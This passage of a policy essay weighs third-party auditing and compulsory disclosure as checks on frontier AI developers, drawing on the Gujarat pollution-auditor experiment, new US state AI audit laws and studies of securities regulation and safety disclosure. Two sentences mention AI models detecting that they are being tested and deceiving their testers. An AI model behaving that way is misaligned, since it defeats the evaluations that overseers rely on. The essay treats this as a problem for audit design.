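An outside safety auditor could fill this gap, but only if the auditor reports the truth. The best evidence on what makes auditors truthful comes from a field experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to hire an environmental auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit,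 while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. This suggests some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
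- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges revisited the plants unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

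Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The repeat readings showed that the old audits were badly corrupted. For soot and other airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, but the repeat readings put 59% over it. Auditors reported 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

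The reform cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems simultaneously, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more pollution at plants in the reformed group, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors joining the scheme. Some bias remained, since auditors in the reformed group placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

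About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that pollution at plants in the reformed group was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

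The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. They also had the most to fear from the regulator, which used its harshest penalties, closure warnings and disconnection from utilities, in more than 70% of its actions against plants that exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% of its actions against plants less than 50% over it. Plants seem to have responded to the penalties that truthful reports would bring, so accurate audits would probably have achieved little under a weak regulator.

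The experiment can't establish which part of the reform produced the results, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy mattered. Reported pollution in that group had fallen through the previous year and jumped just as the new pay began, but the researchers did not randomise the timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their next auditor, auditors would have a reason to be lenient even with repeat readings.

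The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' own spending on pollution equipment, and brought benefits of about $7,300 per plant.

### What carries over to AI

Auditors hired by AI developers would face almost the same conflict of interest, because a developer can replace a strict auditor. In an example from mining, an auditor certified in 2018 that a dam in Brazil belonging to Vale was stable, months before it collapsed. The Gujarat results suggest that professional standards, limits on tenure and the threat of disqualification may not be enough to overcome this conflict. An unusually low audit fee would be a useful warning sign at an AI developer, as it was in Gujarat.

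Measurement is harder in an AI audit. Auditors in Gujarat compared a pollution reading with a legal limit, but no law sets a maximum level of hacking ability for an AI model. Test results can also depend on how skilfully the testers prompt the model and on whether the model detects that it is being tested. Auditors could more reliably check procedure, such as whether the developer completed its planned tests before release.

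Rechecking might be easier for AI in one respect. Smoke from a factory changes from day to day, but a developer can save an exact copy of a model so that a second team can run the same test later. Suppose an auditor reports 100 test results and has falsified five of them. If a second team reruns 20 at random, the chance that it picks at least one of the falsified results is about 68%. An auditor who expected to lose its licence over a single false result would be taking a serious risk. Results vary somewhat between runs, though, so the second team would need to know how large a difference to treat as suspicious.

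Randomly assigning auditors would be harder in frontier AI than in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of similar plants. Only a few organisations can competently examine a frontier model, and they would need time to learn how each developer works. For complex audits with high start-up costs, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years at a time.

### The AI audit rules on the same terms

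Two states have passed laws on outside audits of AI, and neither has adopted the main features of the Gujarat reform.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who rechecks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Nobody routinely |
| Gujarat, reformed | The researchers, at random | A central fund, at a set rate | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the result | Nobody |
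| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer may pay market rates, but not for a particular result | Nobody routinely, though the state can drop a verifier |
| California AB 1405 | No rule | The audited company may pay a reasonable fee | Nobody routinely, though the state can investigate complaints |

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, became law in July 2026 and is the strongest of the three. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement starts a year later. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, it is the first US law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual compliance audits by an outsider. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

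The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's safety section, which requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The section also bans materially false or misleading statements about those risks or how the developer manages them, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Read literally, the law therefore requires an outsider to check some safety claims that a financial auditor skips. The auditor can see unredacted documents, so it could find the missing fortieth test if the framework required it. But the developer writes the framework and could respond by requiring fewer tests.

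An Illinois developer can't pay its auditor less for an unfavourable report, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer can hire a different auditor the following year, and the law doesn't limit how long it can keep a lenient one. The law also doesn't assign any public body to repeat part of the audit. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report and send that version to the state. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report.

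The penalties are also small. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The developer in the earlier example would lose $10 billion by delaying a release, and $3 million is 0.03% of that. By contrast, the dirtiest plants in Gujarat risked losing their power supply.

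The published audit report may matter more than the fine, because it could give investors evidence that managers knew a claim was false, which Rule 10b-5 suits often lack. An Illinois audit report must describe material departures from the law's requirements, so a developer that kept repeating a claim after its auditor had contradicted it would be much easier to sue. This makes a truthful audit more valuable to outsiders, but it also gives the developer a stronger reason to choose an auditor who will find no departures.

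California's governor approved two more laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a category of state-designated safety assessors called independent verification organizations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how assessors can qualify and lose their status. The California State Senate describes the framework as voluntary, and no developer has to hire an assessor, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, a court can treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer worried about lawsuits might therefore want a thorough audit to help it prevent accidents, or just a favourable one to show the court.

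From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI company's controls for compliance with state law to register with California. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from reviewing their own work and individuals from negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. People who held a responsible job in the area under review must wait 12 months before auditing it. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. These rules would prevent some blatant conflicts of interest, but they are more like the safeguards that failed in Gujarat than the reform that worked there.

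Illinois requires an audit, and California will have a list of qualified organisations. A state with both could create a better system by assigning auditors from the list, charging developers a fixed fee and paying a second organisation to repeat a sample of the tests. No state has done this yet. At the federal level, DLA Piper reports that two legislators, one from each party, have released a discussion draft on AI and that independent audits are under consideration.

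The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, and the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. That person could embarrass a company that picked a friendly auditor, but could not use the accord to make the company choose another.

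Earlier that month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An embedded evaluator has a large advantage over an annual auditor because she could learn that a hacking test is unfinished the day before a release, when the company can still postpone it.

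An outside evaluator's independence would depend on the same things as an auditor's: who selected her, who pays her and whether anyone checks her work. She would also need the right to report her findings to the public or a regulator, since a company that let her in voluntarily could also ask her to leave. Disclosure law would give pledges of outside access some force. If Anthropic told investors that outside evaluators had full access to its models when they didn't, it would be making a false statement of present fact.

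## Studies of stock-market listing and shareholder lawsuits

When finance researchers report that a rule made companies take less risk, they usually mean that the companies' returns became less variable. They look at spending on research and new plant, which may not pay off, and at share-price volatility. A company can appear low-risk on all of these measures while endangering many people. *Production and Externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) gives the example of drug companies that market opioids aggressively. The harm from addiction and overdoses can far exceed what the companies will ever pay in court, but for the companies the marketing is a way to sell more of an existing product.

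An AI developer can also take one kind of risk without the other. Suppose it spends $5 billion on an untried way of training models. If the method fails, the shareholders lose their money and nobody else is hurt. Suppose instead that it releases a model built by familiar methods before it has finished testing the model's hacking abilities. The early release brings revenue forward and may make the year's results more predictable, but it puts other people's computers at risk. A rule that prevented the experiment but not the early release would count as a reduction in risk-taking in most of the research.

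### Did Sarbanes-Oxley make companies cautious?

*Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) compared listed US companies with British and Canadian ones that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did not bind. After the Act, investment and other measures of financial risk-taking fell at the US companies relative to the foreign ones. *The chilling effect of Sarbanes-Oxley* (Dey, 2010) reports that the size of the drop was related to a company's board structure, size and research spending. The proposed explanation is that risky projects strain a company's financial controls, and managers then have to report a weakness, which can lower the share price or bring a lawsuit.

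But a lot else happened to American companies around 2002, including the end of the dot-com boom, a recession and the Enron scandal. Albuquerque and Zhu (2018), in *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?*, repeated the comparison and found that the decline had begun in 1999, three years before Congress passed the Act.

Albuquerque and Zhu then ran a cleaner test on Section 404, the part of the Act that requires the reports on internal financial controls. Companies whose publicly held shares were worth more than $75 million in 2002 had to comply in 2004, while those that stayed below that threshold had until the end of 2007. The test compared 455 small US companies on either side of it. The companies that had to comply increased investment more than the others did, their share prices became no less volatile, and their banks gave them better terms. Since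 compliance costs weigh most on small companies, any chilling effect should have been easiest to find among them.

*SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation* (2019) used the same $75 million threshold and found significantly fewer patents, and fewer citations to them, at companies that had to comply. Both results could be right, because a company can keep its research budget and choose safer projects. The drop in patents was larger at companies with a high risk of lawsuits, which is consistent with Albuquerque and Zhu's finding that investment rose more at companies with a low risk. So fear of lawsuits may well discourage some financial risk-taking, though the average effect of the Act is in doubt.

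These findings are hard to apply to frontier AI. At its offering price, Anthropic was worth about 20,000 times the $75 million threshold, and the cost of documenting its financial controls is trivial compared with its spending on computing. More importantly, none of these studies counted injuries, so their results would be the same whether the abandoned projects were dangerous or harmless.

### Completed and withdrawn offerings

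Companies that go public differ from those that stay private, so a simple comparison is misleading. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) instead compared companies that completed a US offering with companies that filed for one but withdrew. The companies that withdrew might still have been weaker, so he used movements in the NASDAQ index while the banks were gathering orders. If the index slumps in those weeks, a company is much more likely to withdraw, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its research. Almost a third of the offerings withdrawn between 1985 and 2003 were withdrawn in 2000, the year the dot-com bubble burst, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013).

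Going public reduced the novelty of a company's inventions by about 40% over the next five years, as measured by how often later patents cited them, but didn't change the number of patents. Companies that stayed private showed no such decline. Bernstein also found that NASDAQ movements didn't predict later innovation once the decision to list was no longer open, which makes it more likely that the listing itself caused the decline.

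Skilled inventors left the newly listed companies, and those who remained became less productive. The companies made up for some of this by hiring new people and buying inventions from outside.

I doubt that a 40% drop in novelty would make AI development safer, although less original research might produce fewer dangerous surprises. A developer can build a more dangerous model by putting more computing power into methods it already knows, and a listed company should find such a predictable project attractive. Research into why models deceive their testers is closer to what Bernstein's companies did less of, since it is original and any payoff is distant. Listing could therefore reduce safety research while models keep getting more capable.

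His design also measures the combined effect of everything that changes when a company lists. The company becomes liable under Section 11 and has to file quarterly reports, analysts start publishing forecasts about it, and its employees get shares they can sell. If the inventors left because they had become rich, disclosure and liability did not cause the decline.

(In 2026 Anthropic completed an offering and OpenAI postponed one, which looks like one of Bernstein's comparisons. But two companies can't support a statistical test, and OpenAI's chief executive gave safety as a reason for waiting, so the decision was not independent of the thing one would want to measure.)

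### Making it harder for shareholders to sue

Shareholders enforce directors' oversight duty through derivative suits. Before bringing one, a shareholder normally has to ask the board to sue. Courts in many states waive this requirement if the directors are too compromised to decide fairly. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states passed universal demand laws, which abolished that exception. In those states, a shareholder must always ask the board first, and if it refuses, she has to persuade a court that the refusal was improper.

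Because states passed these laws in different years, Lin, Liu and Manso (2021), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation*, could compare changes at companies in states with a new law to changes at similar companies elsewhere over the same period. After the laws passed, the affected companies spent more on research. They also produced more patents in fields new to them, more heavily cited patents, and more valuable patents overall. This implies that the threat of shareholder suits had been making managers avoid experiments.

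That conclusion depends on the laws having reduced the threat. Toynbee (2021), in *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks*, describes how she and three colleagues collected derivative suits against US public companies from 1996 to 2015 and found no significant drop after a state adopted such a law. Derivative suits were already rare in those states, and any differences between states seemed to predate the laws. States had usually passed the demand rule as part of a general revision of their company law, and few lawyers treated it as important.

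Managers might still have believed that they were safer from lawsuits, so Toynbee and her colleagues checked whether accounting choices, voluntary disclosure, executive pay and governance changed. Some did, but the effects disappeared after small adjustments to the statistical model, and several of the changes had started before the laws. They did not re-examine patents, and because the data begin in 1996, they don't cover the period before the laws in states that acted earlier. Even so, their results seriously weaken this whole line of research, which by 2021 included more than twenty papers in accounting and finance.

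If Lin and colleagues are right despite this, a developer that is hard to sue is likely to run bolder experiments. SpaceX would be the obvious candidate, because its shareholders face high hurdles to bringing derivative suits. Patent counts are not evidence of whether it would also be more careless with other people's safety.

### Pollution by listed and private companies

In *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, Shive and Forster (2019) measured harm to outsiders directly, using greenhouse gases because the damage is spread across the world and the polluter bears very little of it. They hand-matched Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records to the accounts of 2,345 US companies for 2007 to 2016, and sorted the companies into listed firms, independent private firms, and private firms with a private-equity owner.

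Independent private companies emitted about 33% less than listed ones in the broader of two EPA datasets, and about 72% less in the dataset of the largest emitters. These figures account for differences in industry, state, year, size, debt and physical plant. The gap remained when each private company was paired with the listed company closest to it in size in the same industry. Independent private companies also faced fewer EPA enforcement actions, although among the paired companies the difference was clear only for cases that went to court. The version published in 2020 reports the same overall pattern.

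Doshi, Dowell and Toffel also found that factories owned by listed companies did worse on emissions than those owned by private companies.

The 33% figure calls for caution because it depends on Shive and Forster's adjustments for industry and the other factors. Before those adjustments, independent private companies emitted more per dollar of revenue than listed ones. Private companies of all kinds also made up only about a tenth of the sample with emissions data. For electric utilities, where output is easiest to measure, the gap was much smaller, roughly 17% per unit of electricity. Adjusting for the generators' age halved that gap, and at company level it was then too small to distinguish from chance.

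The private companies were also unusual because many of the independent energy companies are cooperatives owned by their customers. Such cooperatives may have reasons to pollute less that no AI developer, private or public, shares.

The results for private equity are probably more relevant to OpenAI. Companies with private-equity owners polluted about as much as listed ones, though there were few of them. OpenAI is private, but its investors expect to sell their shares one day, and in that respect it resembles a private-equity company more than a farmers' cooperative. The study therefore gives little reason to expect OpenAI to be more careful while it is unlisted. However, Shive and Forster cite research in which restaurants' health records and workplace safety improved after private-equity buyouts, perhaps because dirty kitchens and injured workers cost the new owners money.

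Shive and Forster found no evidence that disclosure reduces pollution. Private companies that had to file annual reports with the SEC emitted more than twice as much as private companies that didn't. Among all companies that filed, those that mentioned greenhouse gases more often also emitted more of them. This is probably because heavy polluters have more to report, and the private filers were mostly large energy producers. But if having to describe a danger strongly encouraged companies to reduce it, we would expect at least some sign of that in the data.

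### What executives give up to meet a forecast

Short-term pressure could explain both less original research and more pollution, since original research and cleaner equipment cost money now and pay off for the company later, if at all. In late 2003, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20 for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*. In the survey, 78% said they would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth, and 55% said they would avoid starting a very profitable project if it meant missing analysts' earnings forecasts for the current quarter.

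The same pressure would apply to a safety test. Suppose analysts expect a developer to take in $20 billion this quarter, including $100 million a day from a new model over the last 21 days. Delaying the release three weeks for the test would move $2.1 billion into the next quarter, and the company would miss the forecast by 10.5%. It may lose very little over the year if its customers wait. The executives in the survey were willing to sacrifice real value to avoid such a miss, and most of the value a developer would sacrifice by not waiting for the test is other people's safety, which doesn't appear in its accounts.

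The same executives said they would rather make harmful business decisions than use accounting choices that the rules allow. Duke's Fuqua School of Business' *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value* reports that this surprised the researchers. The survey took place just over a year after Sarbanes-Oxley, when it had become dangerous to be caught manipulating the accounts. If strict liability for reported figures leads managers to adjust the business instead, a disclosure rule can increase the pressure on anything whose benefit those figures don't show, including safety work.

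These were answers to a questionnaire, not observed decisions, and they concern profit. Shive and Forster tested whether investor pressure increases pollution and found mixed results. Listed companies whose share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news polluted more, which is consistent with that explanation, but the connection disappeared when Shive and Forster controlled for other company characteristics. Arrangements that protect a chief executive from the market were not linked to lower pollution either. Companies that promised their chief executives a large payment on losing the job polluted more, and staggered boards, which make it harder for shareholders to replace the directors, made no difference.

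The findings are mostly consistent if the two meanings of risk are kept separate. Listed companies seem to do less original research and, in the one industry with good evidence, to pollute more. The main disagreements are about causes. The effect attributed to Sarbanes-Oxley may have begun before the Act, and the laws against derivative suits may not have reduced the number of suits. The evidence that listing affects what companies do is stronger than the evidence that disclosure or liability causes the effect.

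### Investor suits after other people are hurt

Shareholders do sue when the main victims of a company's conduct are other people. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Is Everything Securities Fraud?* (2021), Emily Strauss, a law professor at Duke University, mentions cases involving contaminated drugs, a car battery that catches fire and an exploding oil rig. These cases are commonly called event-driven suits, according to *Event Driven Suits and the Rethinking of Securities Litigation* (2023).

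Corporate defence lawyers tend to regard shareholder suits that follow harm to people other than shareholders as frivolous. Strauss (2022) tested that view on 500 securities suits. *Will Mandatory ESG Disclosure Reduce Event-Driven Securities Litigation?* (2021) reports that courts dismissed 55% of the ordinary cases, in which shareholders were the main victims, and that the dismissal rate was almost 20 percentage points lower for cases that followed harm to others. Two lawyers who represent investors cite Strauss's work as evidence that the latter suits are "frequently successful", according to The D&O Diary's *Are Event Driven Cases More Often Frivolous or Successful* (2023).

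Lawyers choose which accidents to sue over, so the low dismissal rate doesn't mean that a typical accident leads to a successful claim. According to Strauss, large institutional investors drive the cases, which follow government investigations into big companies. Those investigations can turn up evidence of what managers knew.

An investor suit could therefore add greatly to a weak public penalty on an AI developer, such as the fine in Illinois for breaking a safety framework. If the state's findings also showed that the developer had misled investors, and the share price fell when they came out, the resulting suit could cost billions. If no agency investigates, investors will have much less evidence to use. Critics of these suits point out that much of the money would go from one group of shareholders to another. Strauss also studied only how the cases ended, not whether the companies became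 safer afterwards.

### Founder control and public-benefit status

Shareholders could replace the managers of most companies in these studies, but they cannot do so at most frontier developers. Musk controls SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and Anthropic's founders have a majority on ordinary matters. Microsoft is the main exception.

A founder with a majority can miss a quarterly forecast without fear of losing the job or the company. In the example of the three-week test, that removes one strong reason to release early, but others remain. Suppose Anthropic, with roughly 18 billion shares, wants to raise $100 billion for computing. At $100 a share it has to sell 1 billion new shares, and at $80 it has to sell 1.25 billion. The lower price leaves the existing owners with about 1.2% less of the company, which they would notice but could tolerate for a delay they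 believed in. The pressure to release early becomes much harder to resist if investors refuse to provide any money, or if employees who hold shares leave when the price drops.

Whether founder control makes a company safer depends on what the founders want. Shive and Forster's tests of ownership are the most relevant evidence, and they don't show a benefit from concentrated power as such. Companies whose chief executive also chaired the board polluted no less than others. Listed companies polluted roughly 10% less for every additional 10 percentage points of their shares held by mutual funds, and those with larger boards also polluted less. Funds may simply prefer cleaner companies. But if they do make companies behave better, founder control weakens that influence as well as the pressure for quick profits, because a fund can't outvote Musk or Anthropic's founders.

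Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and the public benefit named in its charter. This duty gives directors legal protection if a shareholder sues them for delaying a model at a cost of $10 billion. The added protection is limited, because directors of an ordinary company can usually defend a delay too, by arguing that a disaster would have been bad for business.

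The law doesn't require the directors to choose the delay. If they are informed and have no personal stake in the decision, it will normally stand, however they balance the interests involved. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, so people injured by the company's product cannot. At a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares, so many funds could bring a case, though they would have little chance of winning.

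Anyone who controls a company's votes can also easily give up its status as a public benefit corporation. xAI dropped that status in Nevada in 2024, nearly two years before SpaceX acquired it.

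## Studies of compulsory safety disclosure

Listing on a stock exchange changes so much about a company at once that studies of it can't isolate the effect of disclosure. A 2010 US rule comes much closer to isolating it. The rule required listed mine owners to include safety records in their financial reports. Those records were already public on a government website, so the rule mainly changed how many investors saw them.

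### Mines and workplaces

Congress passed Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act a few months after the Massey Energy mine explosion. It requires mine owners that file with the SEC to list serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the company must report it to the SEC within four business days. The rule has no materiality threshold, so companies must disclose even citations that would not matter to investors.

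In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) compared about 2,700 mines covered by the disclosure rule with about 23,500 whose owners didn't file with the SEC. After the rule took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the covered mines relative to the others, and injuries that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week off work fell by 13%. The covered mines averaged 1.45 such injuries per 200,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 100 people. Among 1,000 miners, the rule would therefore prevent about two of the 14 or 15 serious injuries expected in a year.

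The improvement had a price. Coal mines covered by the rule produced 7.1% less coal per hour of work, which Christensen and colleagues convert into extra labour costs of about 0.9% of revenue. (Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* gives 0.9% as the fall in productivity itself, a slip that also appears in the draft's abstract.)

The main doubt is that public anger over the disaster that prompted the rule might have pushed listed owners to improve more than private ones even if Congress had done nothing. Christensen and colleagues compared how the two groups responded to a 2006 safety law, which followed similar accidents and applied to every mine, and found no difference. That is reassuring, though public attention may have fallen on different companies in 2010.

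Minor citations, which companies don't have to disclose, also fell. If inspectors had gone easier on listed owners once serious citations had to appear in SEC filings, they would have had reason to write more minor citations instead.

Investors seem to have noticed the filings. Before the rule, share prices didn't react detectably when the regulator posted an imminent-danger order on its website. After the rule, shares fell by an average of 0.7% over five days when a company reported an order in a filing. The fall was largest for a company's first such filing, at about 2% over two days. Mutual funds also sold shares, particularly funds that advertise socially responsible investment. These estimates are imprecise, and investors may not be the whole explanation. Managers may have disliked the publicity, or paid more attention to safety because they had to sign the reports.

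Publicity can also affect companies that it doesn't name. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace-safety regulator, began sending local newspapers and trade publications a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection exceeded a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used that cutoff to estimate the effect on other workplaces. A company penalised $41,000 is probably much like one penalised $39,000, but only the first was the subject of a press release. He found that a single press release improved compliance at other workplaces by the same amount as 210 extra inspections would have, and that injuries fell too.

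In an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) reports that workplaces in the same sector and within 5 kilometres of the publicised one had 73% fewer violations. The improvement appeared only in areas with strong unions, but it included non-union workplaces there. Johnson attributes it to employers' fear of what workers might demand if they read similar news about their own workplace.

It is harder to say how much of this effect came from fear of publicity, because a press release also reminds nearby managers that OSHA inspects workplaces and issues large fines. The union pattern suggests that this reminder doesn't explain the whole effect. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The draft conservatively estimated that one press release had the same effect as 40 inspections, about a fifth of the published figure.

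### Drinking water and stolen data

Since the late 1990s, American community water systems have had to produce an annual report for their customers that lists any violations of drinking-water standards. Systems with at least 10,000 customers had to mail it, smaller ones could publish it in a newspaper, and the smallest only had to provide it on request. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and found that those required to mail their reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44%. These systems reduced severe health violations by 40% to 57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

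Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the work to the whole country. Health-based violations fell by about a third and stayed lower for at least four years. But how a system delivered the report made little reliable difference, which casts doubt on whether mailing explains the Massachusetts result. This finding also leaves the national estimate with a weaker comparison group. Because every community system had to produce a report, the estimate depends heavily on comparing violations before and after the change, and the same law overhauled other drinking-water rules that could also have affected violations.

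Customers could not easily have forced the improvement, because nearly all water systems are local monopolies. Violations also did not fall further where customers had higher incomes or particular political leanings. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the systems' operators learned from having to measure and report their own failures.

Some of the reported improvement may not be real. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health-based violations to the national database. Earlier research also found that some water systems chose their samples to avoid detecting a violation, and Baker and colleagues couldn't check for this across more than 46,000 systems.

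Data-breach notices are the closest match to reports of AI incidents. A company has to disclose its own failure, which may harm outsiders, and it may be the only one that knows about it. By the end of 2009, 45 US states required companies to tell people when someone had probably stolen their personal information. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared states as they adopted these laws with states that had not yet adopted them. The laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1% on average.

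That figure is modest, and it changed considerably as the research progressed. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reported that an early version, covering 2002 to 2007, found a reduction of just 2%. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quoted the researchers as finding no statistically significant effect. The later version had two more years of data and more states with laws. Kesari notes in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* that states also differ in whether companies must notify regulators and in who can enforce the law. An average may therefore combine effective and ineffective laws.

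Romanosky and colleagues measured the effect of breach disclosure laws using identity theft complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission. They couldn't rely on counts of reported breaches, because the laws make companies report breaches they used to keep quiet, so the total rises even if security is improving. Using complaints avoids this problem but makes the laws' effect harder to detect, since the complaints include thefts from stolen wallets and mail. In one survey, 56% of victims didn't know how the thief had got their information.

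The study measures the combined effect of precautions taken by companies and their customers, so even a reliable estimate of 6.1% would not show that companies had become more careful. A notified customer can cancel a card or freeze her credit file, which prevents some identity theft even if the company never improves its security.

Supporters of breach disclosure laws expect the fear of losing customers to make companies improve their security. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether Home Depot, a home-improvement chain, lost customers to its main rival, Lowe's, after hackers stole the details of about 56 million of its customers' payment cards in 2014. They compared sales at 188 stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with sales at 114 that did not. If angry customers had switched, sales should have fallen more at the stores near a Lowe's.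 Hydari and colleagues found no sign of this in the 11 weeks from the disclosure.

The comparison would miss a loss of customers that was equal in both groups. The sales estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a relative fall of up to about 18%, though the figures for store visits make a relative fall of more than about 5% unlikely. In its warning to investors that September, Home Depot discussed lawsuits and repair costs but didn't mention losing customers.

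### Surgery results and toxic releases

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart-bypass patients by hospital, and later by surgeon. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but doctors could see things about a patient that the adjustment missed. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these two states with patients elsewhere from 1987 to 1994.

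Deaths within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point, but surgeons had also shifted towards healthier patients, so the fall alone doesn't show that care improved. Dranove and colleagues therefore also looked at everyone admitted with a heart attack, a group that hospitals can't easily choose. Among the sicker patients, who had also been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of roughly 9%. Spending also rose. In a survey that the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said the published results had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

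A surgeon's published death rate can fall even as more of the people who need her care die. In a hypothetical example, a surgeon has 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die after surgery, and 10 very sick ones, of whom 20% die. If she operates on all 100, an average of 3.8 die. If she refuses the 10 sickest, her published death rate drops from 3.8% to 2%. But if 30% of those 10 die without surgery, average deaths among the original 100 rise to 4.8.

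The evidence against report cards covers only their first few years. Dranove and colleagues say long-run benefits could be large, for example if weak surgeons stop operating. They also found that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have suited them better.

Factories that release toxic chemicals above a threshold must report their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency. As Romanosky and colleagues recount, Hamilton (1995) found that the first reports lowered the polluters' share prices by 0.3%, and Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies with the largest falls later cut their emissions most. But the law lets a factory estimate its releases instead of measuring them, so reported releases can fall when only the formula has changed. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings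 from government air monitors, which did not always show the large drops that factories had claimed.

### What the successful rules had in common

| | What people could count | Who checked it | Who could react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine records | Citations and serious injuries | Federal inspectors | Investors |
| OSHA press releases | Violations and serious accidents | Federal inspectors | Workers, where unions were strong |
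| Water reports | Breaches of federal standards | State regulators, relying on the systems' samples | Customers, who couldn't switch |
| Breach notices | Complaints of identity theft | Often nobody, if the company missed the breach | People who could freeze their credit |
| Surgery results | Deaths after surgery | State agencies | Patients and the doctors who referred them |
| Toxic releases | Quantities of chemicals | Little routine checking | Investors |

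The clearest improvements came where government inspectors produced the record and the companies had no say in what it contained. Both cases also involved a harm that occurred often enough to be counted, a common legal standard, and readers who could put pressure on the company.

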